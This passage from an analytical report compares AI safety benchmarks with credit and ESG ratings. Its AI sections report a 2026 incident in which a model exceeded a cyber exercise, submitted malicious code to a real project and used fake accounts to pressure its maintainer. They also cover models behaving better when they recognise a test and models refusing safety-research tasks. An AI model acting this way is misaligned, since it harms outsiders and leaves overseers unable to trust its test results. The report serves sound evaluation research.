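A developer that tests 27 versions therefore scores about nine points higher than an equally good rival that tests one. Most of that gain comes from the first few versions, so limiting developers to five versions would still leave a large advantage.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores are within the expected statistical noise, with margins of error of about 27 and 20 points. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by choosing the best result. The higher score is 7.5 points above the average of the two, which is about what luck alone would produce. With the same margins of error, the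 best of 27 equally good versions would score roughly 20 to 28 points too high.

LMArena also said that any developer may submit as many private versions as it likes, as long as there is capacity. The policy still favours large developers because they have more versions to submit. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with those developers on Arena, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

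The real versions surely differed in quality, so choosing the top scorer also tends to pick a better model. If 70% of the variation in scores comes from differences in quality, then on average 70% of the top scorer's lead over the other versions is real and the rest is luck. A fresh test of the top scorer would remove the part due to luck.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every result permanently, including those for private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Their evidence comes from a popularity ranking, but a developer could also test several versions on any safety benchmark it can run privately and publish only the best score, much as bond issuers can shop for ratings.

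### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also score well by refusing too often, which researchers call over-refusal. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an early case. Some of the company's models got a perfect score on a test of social bias, but Anthropic then found that they weren't answering the questions.

Over-refusal can raise a safety score. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion level and refuses everything above a threshold. It refuses 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The developer then lowers the threshold until the model refuses 95% of harmful requests. If the suspicion levels of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the model will now refuse about 11% of harmless requests. It is no better at telling the two apart, but its score on a benchmark of only harmful requests will rise from 80% to 95%.

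If the hospital receives 5,000 questions a day and ten of them are harmful, the change prevents one or two harmful answers. It also turns away about 430 more harmless questions each day, some of which may be urgent, such as a question about an accidental overdose. This is why Artificial Analysis's Safety Index gives credit for answering harmless requests.

Refusals can also weaken the evidence that a model behaves safely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so refusals leave fewer tasks on which to test for sabotage. If a model accepts only 100 of 200 tasks and sabotages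 none, testers can rule out a sabotage rate above about 3% on the tasks it accepts. If it had accepted all 200 and sabotaged none, they could rule out a rate above about 1.5%.

### The July 2026 incident

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

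In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

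*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the model's behaviour severe. No one was attacking the model, so a score for resistance to jailbreaks might not have given any warning.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI in a simulator, so that nothing reached the real internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, which they edited to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

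Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This is a problem for benchmarks that ask a model to judge whether an action is acceptable, because Mythos 5 could have answered correctly and then done the opposite.

### Did the newer models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in the models' reasoning when they did not.

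| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
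| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that the attack would be difficult, so it might attack more often where attacks are easier. AgentHarm has a similar weakness, since a model can get a good safety score by being incapable.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. They also flagged much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model reliably acts as its developer intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Both rates were well below those of the newer Claude models.

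These two trends are hard to separate. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test and attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't. Then

measured attack rate = 60% × share of runs in which it doesn't recognise the test.

Suppose an old model and a new model would both attack 60% of the time in real use, but never when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises the test in 2% of runs and the new model in 80%, their measured attack rates are about 59% and 12%. The new model looks about five times as safe, even though it is just as likely to attack in real use.

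Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the lower rates to better alignment, but the size of the drop suggests that some of the improvement is real. On the assumptions above, awareness alone could explain the 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 only if the model recognised the test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but 99.5% is a demanding threshold.

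Awareness of being tested can also make a model's score worse than it should be. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks its environment is fake may attack more freely than it would in the real world, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate could be too high. An outside rater who sees only the attack rate can't tell whether awareness has raised or lowered it.

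XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains why newer models behaved better. Anthropic puts more weight on training. The evidence for this comes partly from an earlier assessment in September of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. In that assessment, Anthropic describes how Mythos 5 and some other models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with a task. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced this biased reasoning on a test that developers had kept out of training.

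Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident from that group. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. The tests count different actions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a buyer couldn't tell from them whether a newer model is likely to misbehave once in three runs or once in 300. Mythos 5 did worst of the three in both tests, so the tests are much better for ranking the models (discrimination) than for estimating how often each will misbehave (calibration).

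Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of problems this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the problem may be growing. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to estimate how often awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice during its audits. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic said little about whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

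Testers could measure the effect of test awareness by running the same scenario in two versions, one without the details that make it look artificial. If a model attacks more often in the realistic version, it probably attacked less in the other because it recognised the test. Comparing runs in which the model did and didn't mention a test is easier but less convincing, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also differ in other ways.

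### When training and testing resemble each other

AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. Scores would rise whether a model had learned to behave well or to recognise what its developer tests.

Anthropic's response to its incidents shows how scores could diverge from behaviour without any bad intent. The company sensibly added tests that target the same behaviours, including an exercise with no permitted solution. But if Anthropic also trains its models on similar exercises, a future model could learn to pass them and still misbehave elsewhere. The held-out test offers some protection, although a company's held-out tests may resemble its training exercises because the same people design both.

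Cotra doesn't think outside verification of companies' current claims can solve this, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Publishing more evidence partly conflicts with the need to keep test items hidden, but raters could ease the conflict by publishing old items once they have replaced them.

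Testers can't always publish everything, and Cotra says that METR left its prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face incident. But a reader who knows how testers set up a scenario can at least consider whether the model might have recognized it as a test.

### Which remedies need the developer's help

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. In it, Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Anthropic wants such tests to measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, separately from its capabilities, and to account for the harm's severity. It also wants them to check whether the model did the right thing with a given input, including a well-meant question that carries a risk, such as one about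 the right dose of a drug. An automatic refusal to answer that question shouldn't count as a pass.

In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic more explicitly asks researchers to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to treat both harmful answers and over-refusal as failures. Outside raters can follow all of this advice without a developer's permission, but other remedies require information that only the developer has.

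| Problem | What a rater can do alone | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | Write new items, keep them hidden and replace them often | Searching the training data for copies |
| Picking the best result | Test the released product and publish every result | Finding out how many versions the developer tried |
| Refusing harmless requests | Include harmless requests and report both rates | Nothing |
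| Recognising the test | Make scenarios resemble real use | Reading the model's full reasoning and comparing tests with real use |

Over-refusal is the easiest problem to fix, so raters have little excuse for ignoring it in a safety score. Selective reporting is nearly as easy to fix if the rater chooses which models to test and uses an ordinary customer account. A new test removes the luck in the result the developer chose to report, even if the rater doesn't know how many versions came before it. The main drawback is that the rater has to repeat the test whenever the product changes.

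A rater's best defence against contamination is to write test items that don't resemble existing ones. A hospital, for example, could write a few hundred requests based on its own appointments system. A developer is unlikely to have trained on anything very similar, but the hospital would have to invent the patients and might make them unconvincing.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the hardest problem for outside raters. AISI could count how often models mentioned being tested because it could read their full reasoning, but the public versions of many closed models show only a summary or nothing. Even full reasoning may leave out what the model noticed. An outside rater could make its scenarios more realistic but would struggle to check whether the changes had worked.

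Some evaluators are starting to get better access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows. Such a team could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use, and check whether training exercises resemble the published benchmarks.

Outside raters can already do much more with open-weight models. They can run these models on their own machines, which keeps test items away from the developer, read the full reasoning, and study the model's internal state. They still can't see the training data unless the developer publishes it, so they may not be able to tell whether a good score came from training on similar tests.

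## Credit ratings: good at ordering companies, wrong on mortgage securities

Every year, credit rating agencies publish a comparison of their earlier grades with what later happened to the borrowers, which AI raters apparently haven't done. Defaults are usually public, so outsiders can make the same comparison. The agencies' record is good for companies but terrible for securities made from American mortgages just before 2008, although they used the same letter grades for both.

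### What a rating claims

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The agencies S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most ratings. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC, with D for a borrower that has defaulted. Investors call BBB and above "investment grade" and anything lower "speculative grade", or junk.

S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines its ratings in words. It describes an AAA borrower's capacity to meet its commitments as "extremely strong" without giving a default rate. S&P presents its ratings as opinions that rank default risk and says it doesn't audit the information it receives, so a rating depends partly on honest disclosure, as the AI Safety Index does.

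### Checking the grades against defaults

To test its ratings, an agency lists every company it rates on January 1 and counts how many in each grade default over the next one, three or five years. The agency sets the grades before the defaults happen, so the counts test whether the grades predict default. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers 44 years, and its 2024 group contains 6,815 companies.

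| Grade on January 1 | Average default rate, one year | Lowest and highest year | Average default rate, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0% in every year | 0.34% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0% to 0.38% | 0.28% |
| A | 0.05% | 0% to 0.38% | 0.41% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0% to 0.99% | 1.42% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0% to 4.24% | 6.00% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% to 13.84% | 16.37% |
| CCC or lower | 26.12% | 0% to 49.46% | 48.18% |

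Credit ratings order companies almost perfectly by how often they fail. AAA companies failed slightly more often than AA companies over five years, but so few companies are rated AAA that a handful of failures can cause this.

The default rate for any one grade is much less stable. B-rated companies defaulted at 55 times the rate in 1991 as in 2007, and B-rated companies in 2007 defaulted less often than BBB-rated companies in 2002. Corporate ratings are therefore much better at ranking companies by risk (discrimination) than at indicating how likely they are to default (calibration). To estimate how many B-rated companies will default next year, an investor also needs a view on the economy.

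### The accuracy ratio

Agencies use the accuracy ratio, which S&P calls the Gini ratio, to summarise how well their grades order companies. It is 0 if the grades are no better than random and 1 if all the defaults occur among the lowest-rated companies. It suits this purpose better than a rank correlation because each company either defaults or doesn't.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated companies default.

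| Grade | Companies | Defaults | Running share of companies | Running share of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 25 | 10% | 50% |
| B | 400 | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| A | 500 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives a curve with an area of 0.78 beneath it. Random grades would give a straight diagonal and an area of 0.5. Perfect grades would put all 50 defaulters in the bottom 5% of companies, for an area of 0.975. The accuracy ratio is the share of the possible improvement that the rater achieved:

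(0.78 − 0.5) / (0.975 − 0.5) = 0.59.

If we pick one defaulter and one survivor at random, the defaulter has the lower grade 67% of the time and the higher grade 8% of the time. The ratio is also the difference between these two figures, 59%.

S&P's one-year accuracy ratio was 89.4% in 2024 and has averaged 82.9% since 1981. At that average, when a company that defaulted within a year is compared with one that didn't, the defaulter had the lower rating about 91% of the time, counting ties as half. Companies rated CCC or lower at the start of 2024 made up 5% of the total and accounted for 75% of the year's defaults.

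Ratings are less accurate over longer periods, with an average ratio of 75.1% over three years and 69.2% over seven. For financial companies, the seven-year ratio is 59.7%. Some failures are also sudden. S&P rated Silicon Valley Bank BBB+, comfortably investment grade, a year before it failed in March 2023.

S&P calculates these figures itself, and two features make its ratings look more predictive than they are. The first is that many defaulters are already in obvious trouble on January 1, so a low rating doesn't always predict much. This can't explain the whole result, because companies' first ratings also rank them correctly. Of the companies first rated CCC+ or below, 43.2% eventually defaulted, compared with 21.2% of those first rated B and 3.2% of those first rated A.

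The other problem is that S&P helps decide what counts as a default. In 2024, 59% of defaults were distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept less than the borrower originally promised. S&P counts such a deal as a default only if it considers the borrower distressed, and a low rating already reflects much the same opinion. The outcome therefore overlaps a little with the rating, though not for bankruptcies and missed payments.

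### Turning mortgages into AAA securities

Very few companies earn the top grade, and only seven in S&P's 2024 group had it. By contrast, more than half of the structured securities that Moody's rated were AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009).

To make a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after the others are wiped out, so the bank can make a safe security out of risky loans.

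Suppose a pool holds 100 loans. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall everywhere. In that case 37% of the loans default on average, compared with 7% otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%, since 0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 7% = 10%. But when prices fall, more than 20 loans almost always default, so the top tranche loses money about one time in ten. Its risk has risen more than a hundredfold, even though the average quality of the loans has not changed.

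A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process with tranches instead of loans. Banks often built CDOs from the middle tranches of many RMBS. In the example, a middle tranche that starts losing money at the 16th default has a 4% chance of doing so if defaults are independent. In a pool of 100 such tranches from different RMBS, all independent of each other, the chance that more than 20 lose money is below one in a billion. But if house prices can fall everywhere at once, nearly all the tranches can lose money together, and the top of the CDO again fails about one time in ten. The second round of pooling therefore makes the risk estimate far more wrong when the assumption about correlation is mistaken.

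So an AAA rating on these products depended heavily on the assumptions that house prices wouldn't fall sharply across the country and that loans in different places would mostly fail separately. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, losses in one region were supposed to be offset by successful loans in another. Rising prices had also hidden weak lending, because borrowers who couldn't pay could sell the house or refinance. When prices fell nationwide, many loans in different regions failed at the same time.

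### Downgrades and actual losses

The rating errors on mortgage securities were very large. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The commission found in its final report that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 structured tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs on one day in January 2008, according to the US Senate's 2011 investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

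But downgrades are imperfect evidence because they record changes in the rater's opinion, not investors' losses. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) adds up the losses on RMBS issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost 2.3% on average. Ospina and Uhlig consider the misrating of AAA securities modest.

The 2.3% loss on AAA mortgage securities was far from total, but it was still a poor result for that rating. If lenders lose about 60% of their money in a default, a 2.3% loss is equivalent to a default rate of nearly 4%. In S&P's figures for companies outside finance, 0.22% of those rated AAA default within ten years, and 3.27% of those rated BBB do. On average, the AAA mortgage securities therefore performed roughly like BBB companies. The CDOs made from lower tranches did much worse, and the commission described them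 as among the "most ill-fated assets" of the crisis.

### Why a good record with companies didn't help

When the agencies rated the mortgage products of 2006, they had already watched ordinary companies go through many recessions, but they had little comparable experience with loans to people with weak credit. Senate investigators found that they lacked performance data both for these loans and for periods of falling house prices. Moody's had no model designed specifically for subprime securities until late 2006, after it had already rated nearly 19,000 of them, according to the commission.

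The second difference is that a bank could design a mortgage security to get a particular rating, while a company exists for other reasons. The agencies published their criteria and let banks use their models, so a bank could adjust a deal until the top tranche just qualified for a AAA rating. It could also exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gives two groups of borrowers the same 10% chance of default, but the true rates are 8% and 14%. The second group probably pays higher interest, so a bank that wants the most income for a given rating will buy those loans. Even if the model were right on average across all mortgages, it would underestimate defaults among the ones that ended up in the pool.

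The agencies also depended on fewer customers for mortgage securities. A typical company sells bonds only occasionally, and its fees are a tiny part of an agency's income. A handful of investment banks arranged mortgage deals constantly and could take that business to another agency. According to the commission, structured products brought in 33% of Moody's revenue in 2000 and 44% in 2006.

On all three points, AI models look more like mortgage securities than like companies. The models have short histories, developers can tune them against known tests, and there are few large developers. Unlike credit rating agencies, most AI raters don't charge the developers they grade.

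### Does the issuer's money raise the grade?

Rating agencies once charged investors to read their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did so in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The comparison with Moody's rules out economic changes that affected both agencies equally as the cause of the rise. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

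The higher ratings could have been more accurate, though, if S&P had been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. It reinterprets the rise that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that ratings became more informative. One plausible reason is that a company tells more to an agency it has hired.

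Both findings could be right. Charging issuers may give an agency better information about them and also a reason to rate them generously. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much the issuer's business is worth to the agency.

A more recent study, *Do Rating Agencies Benefit*, shows that an agency can profit from giving higher ratings. In 2010, Moody's and Fitch adjusted their scales for American local government bonds, which raised many ratings although the borrowers' finances hadn't changed. The study used this change as a natural experiment, together with fee disclosures that some places require. It found that Moody's and Fitch earned larger fees and gained market share after the change, though this doesn't show that they raised the ratings for the money.

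### More competition, better ratings?

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tested whether S&P and Moody's produced better ratings as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival. They compared industries, since Fitch grew faster in some than in others. Where Fitch's share rose more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings agreed less with the interest rates that investors demanded and predicted default less well.

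Because customers choose the rater, agencies may compete by being generous instead of accurate, which would explain the result. But Fitch may have grown faster in industries that were already different. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition harmed corporate ratings is therefore mixed.

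The evidence on CDOs is stronger because researchers could compare an agency's ratings with its own model. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency often rated a larger share of a CDO AAA than its model implied, and these increases tended to be largest where the model's AAA share was smallest. The likely legitimate reasons for these adjustments explained little of the pattern, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

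Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA. After accounting for this and the analysts' adjustments, they concluded that the average AAA tranche had enough protection for only a BBB rating. The study can't show what the analysts were thinking, but the CDOs their adjustments helped most did worse afterwards, which is not what we would expect if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes.

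### Shopping for the best rating

Rating shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. An issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then pays for and publishes only the most favourable. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this with agencies whose estimates are right on average but differ by chance, and differ more for complicated assets.

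If the errors follow a bell curve, the better of two ratings is too high by about 0.56 times the typical error, and the best of three by about 0.85 times. In notches, meaning single steps such as the one from A to A+, that gives:

| Type of asset | Typical error | Best of two ratings | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bond | 0.3 notches | 0.2 too high | 0.3 too high |
| Complex security | 3 notches | 1.7 too high | 2.5 too high |

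The arithmetic is the same as for a developer that tests many private versions on Arena. Skreta and Veldkamp explain why shopping for ratings might have done little harm for decades and then a great deal. Agencies nearly agree on a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. They disagree more about complex securities, which made shopping worthwhile. In their model, a new competitor makes ratings inflation worse because it gives the issuer another rating to choose from. Letting investors commission the ratings reduces the bias, but may leave nobody willing to pay for them, since investors who haven't paid can also benefit from the information.

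If ratings shopping drove the failures before 2008, securities with only one rating should have done worst, because the issuer may have hidden a worse rating from another agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence for this. Agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches that only one agency had rated, especially if that agency was S&P.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Each agency also adjusted its ratings upward more when the other's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that the agencies matched each other's leniency to win business, which the researchers call catering.

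Requiring agencies to publish every preliminary rating would do a lot to reduce shopping but little to reduce catering, because all the published ratings would be too high. AI raters could face the same problem if developers could choose among several auditors.

### The agencies' defence

Rating agencies argue that selling good grades would hurt them, because their business depends on investors' trust and no single fee is worth the damage of a bad rating. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument. The record on companies fits it well. Agencies have charged issuers for half a century, and corporate ratings still put borrowers in nearly the right order.

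There is also good evidence that many people believed the mortgage ratings. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS arranged many of the CDOs and, according to the commission, lost heavily because they had kept the tranches that seemed safest. A bank that knew the AAA ratings were worthless would have sold everything it could. This suggests a shared mistake about house prices more than deliberate deception, at least at the top of those banks.

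Reputation seems to have been weaker protection for mortgage products, since agencies collected their fees immediately and a bad rating might take years to become visible. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concludes that accurate ratings of high-risk RMBS and CDOs were against the agencies' short-term financial interest, and that their analysts knew of the growing risks in the mortgage market. The honest mistake and the incentive can both be part of the explanation, since an optimistic assumption is easier to leave unexamined when it brings in business.

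Changing who pays would bring other problems. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* offers preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors tend to give ratings that suit the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the incentive to inflate grades would not by itself make them accurate. Hospitals that paid for AI ratings might similarly prefer a rater that approved the assistant they had already bought.

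Regulators also contributed. Before the crisis, they let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, which made a AAA rating valuable even to buyers who doubted it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. Governments that write AI grades into purchasing rules could create the same kind of demand from buyers who need the grade but care little whether it is right.

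### After 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to examine every registered rating agency each year. It also required agencies to strengthen their internal controls and disclose more, and required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. SEC rules also require a bank that arranges a structured product to share its data with agencies it hasn't hired, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings. The European Union put agencies under a single supervisor and now requires two ratings for structured products.

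Issuers still pay for their ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank did little to change this, and that Senate investigators also wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by accuracy. The SEC instead makes the agencies publish their default statistics in a standard form, so readers can rank them. AI raters have no comparable duty, and either approach would be a large improvement for them.

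It is hard to show that the Dodd-Frank reforms made corporate ratings more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies afterwards gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The new legal risks seem to have made the agencies more cautious, and a rater that fears blame for missed failures can protect itself by lowering all its ratings without making them more accurate.

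S&P's accuracy ratio for 2024 was well above average, which S&P attributes largely to the concentration of defaults in its lowest category. No company rated A or higher at the start of a year had defaulted within that year since 2009, partly because there had been no other banking crisis like the one in 2008, when 0.38% of A-rated companies defaulted.

The newest evidence on structured products comes from KBRA (2026), a smaller agency that compared its ratings with defaults from 2011 to 2025. Across everything it rates, speculative-grade ratings had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of investment-grade ratings, and lower grades generally did worse within structured finance as well. That is encouraging, but the period included no housing crash as large as the one that began in 2007. Mortgage ratings from before 2006 would also have looked good in a test that ended before house prices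 fell.

Baghai and Becker (2020) found that the old incentives survived the reforms. Their *Reputations and Credit Ratings* follows S&P after 2011, when a procedural mistake damaged its reputation and shut it out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. S&P then eased its standards relative to its competitors and won back some of the business. If reputation worked as the agencies say, S&P should have become stricter to regain investors' trust.

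## ESG scores: disagreement between raters and weak links to conduct

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores grade companies on matters such as pollution, working conditions and how the board operates. Moody's and S&P sell these scores as well as credit ratings. No single event shows whether an ESG score was right, as a default can for a credit rating, and raters disagree far more about ESG than about credit. AI trustworthiness scores also combine many traits and have no agreed outcome to be checked against, so ESG scores are probably a closer comparison than credit ratings.

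ESG ratings began in the 1980s, mainly for specialised investors such as religious groups. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets have committed to using ESG information. By 2022 there were more than 140 raters worldwide, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026).

### What an ESG score combines

A rater collects indicators, such as a factory's emissions or the number of lawsuits by workers. It converts them to a common scale, gives each a weight and adds them up. In the data that Berg and colleagues collected, Moody's used 38 indicators and Refinitiv, a financial data company, used 282.

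It is less clear whether the total measures a company's effect on the world or the world's effect on the company's profits. A chemical company that poisons a river in a country with no enforcement does a lot of harm but may face little financial risk. A hotel company that pollutes very little may face a large risk from rising seas. According to the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for sustainability reports, most ESG ratings assess financial risk (cited in Boucher, Le Lann and colleagues, 2023). Many people who buy ESG funds probably assume that the scores measure harm.

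### How much the raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared ESG scores from six raters for the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. If scores follow bell curves, two raters with a correlation of 0.54 will disagree 32% of the time about which of two randomly chosen companies is better. For credit ratings, Berg and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.99 from older data, which implies disagreement about 5% of the time.

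Raters agreed even less about some components of the ESG score. The average correlation between raters was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. A company could rank in the top 10% according to Sustainalytics, the rater that agreed most with the others, and below average according to another rater.

Some disagreements were about simple facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, but the raters' scores for this had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying and indigenous rights, the scores from some pairs of raters were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one rater tended to do badly with the other.

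The issuer-pays arrangement can't explain why ESG raters disagree more than credit agencies do, because investors usually pay for ESG ratings. Credit agencies probably agree more because they are all trying to predict default and can learn from the companies that do default.

### Three ways to reverse a ranking

Berg and colleagues trace disagreement to three sources. Raters may cover different topics (scope), give the same topics different importance (weight), or use different indicators for the same topic (measurement). Any of these differences can reverse a ranking, as an example with two invented companies shows.

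The first rater gives Alder 80 points for pollution and 40 for labour practices, and gives Birch 50 and 60. Each topic counts for half of the total score. The other three raters each differ from the first in one way.

| Rater | What it does | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Counts pollution and labour equally | 60 | 55 |
| Different weights | Counts labour three times as much as pollution | 50 | 57.5 |
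| Different scope | Adds lobbying (Alder 30, Birch 60) and counts all three equally | 50 | 56.7 |
| Different measurement | Judges pollution by written policies instead of emissions (Alder 55, Birch 70) | 47.5 | 65 |

An investor with the detailed scores can easily undo the second rater's weights or leave out the third rater's lobbying score. The fourth rater's result is harder to deal with, because the investor has to find out which indicator reflects what Alder actually does.

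Berg and colleagues measured the three sources of disagreement in real ratings by sorting 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimating the weight each rater gave to each category. For each pair of raters, they attributed differences to scope when they came from categories only one rater covered. They then applied the same weights to the shared categories and attributed the differences that persisted to measurement. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to weight.

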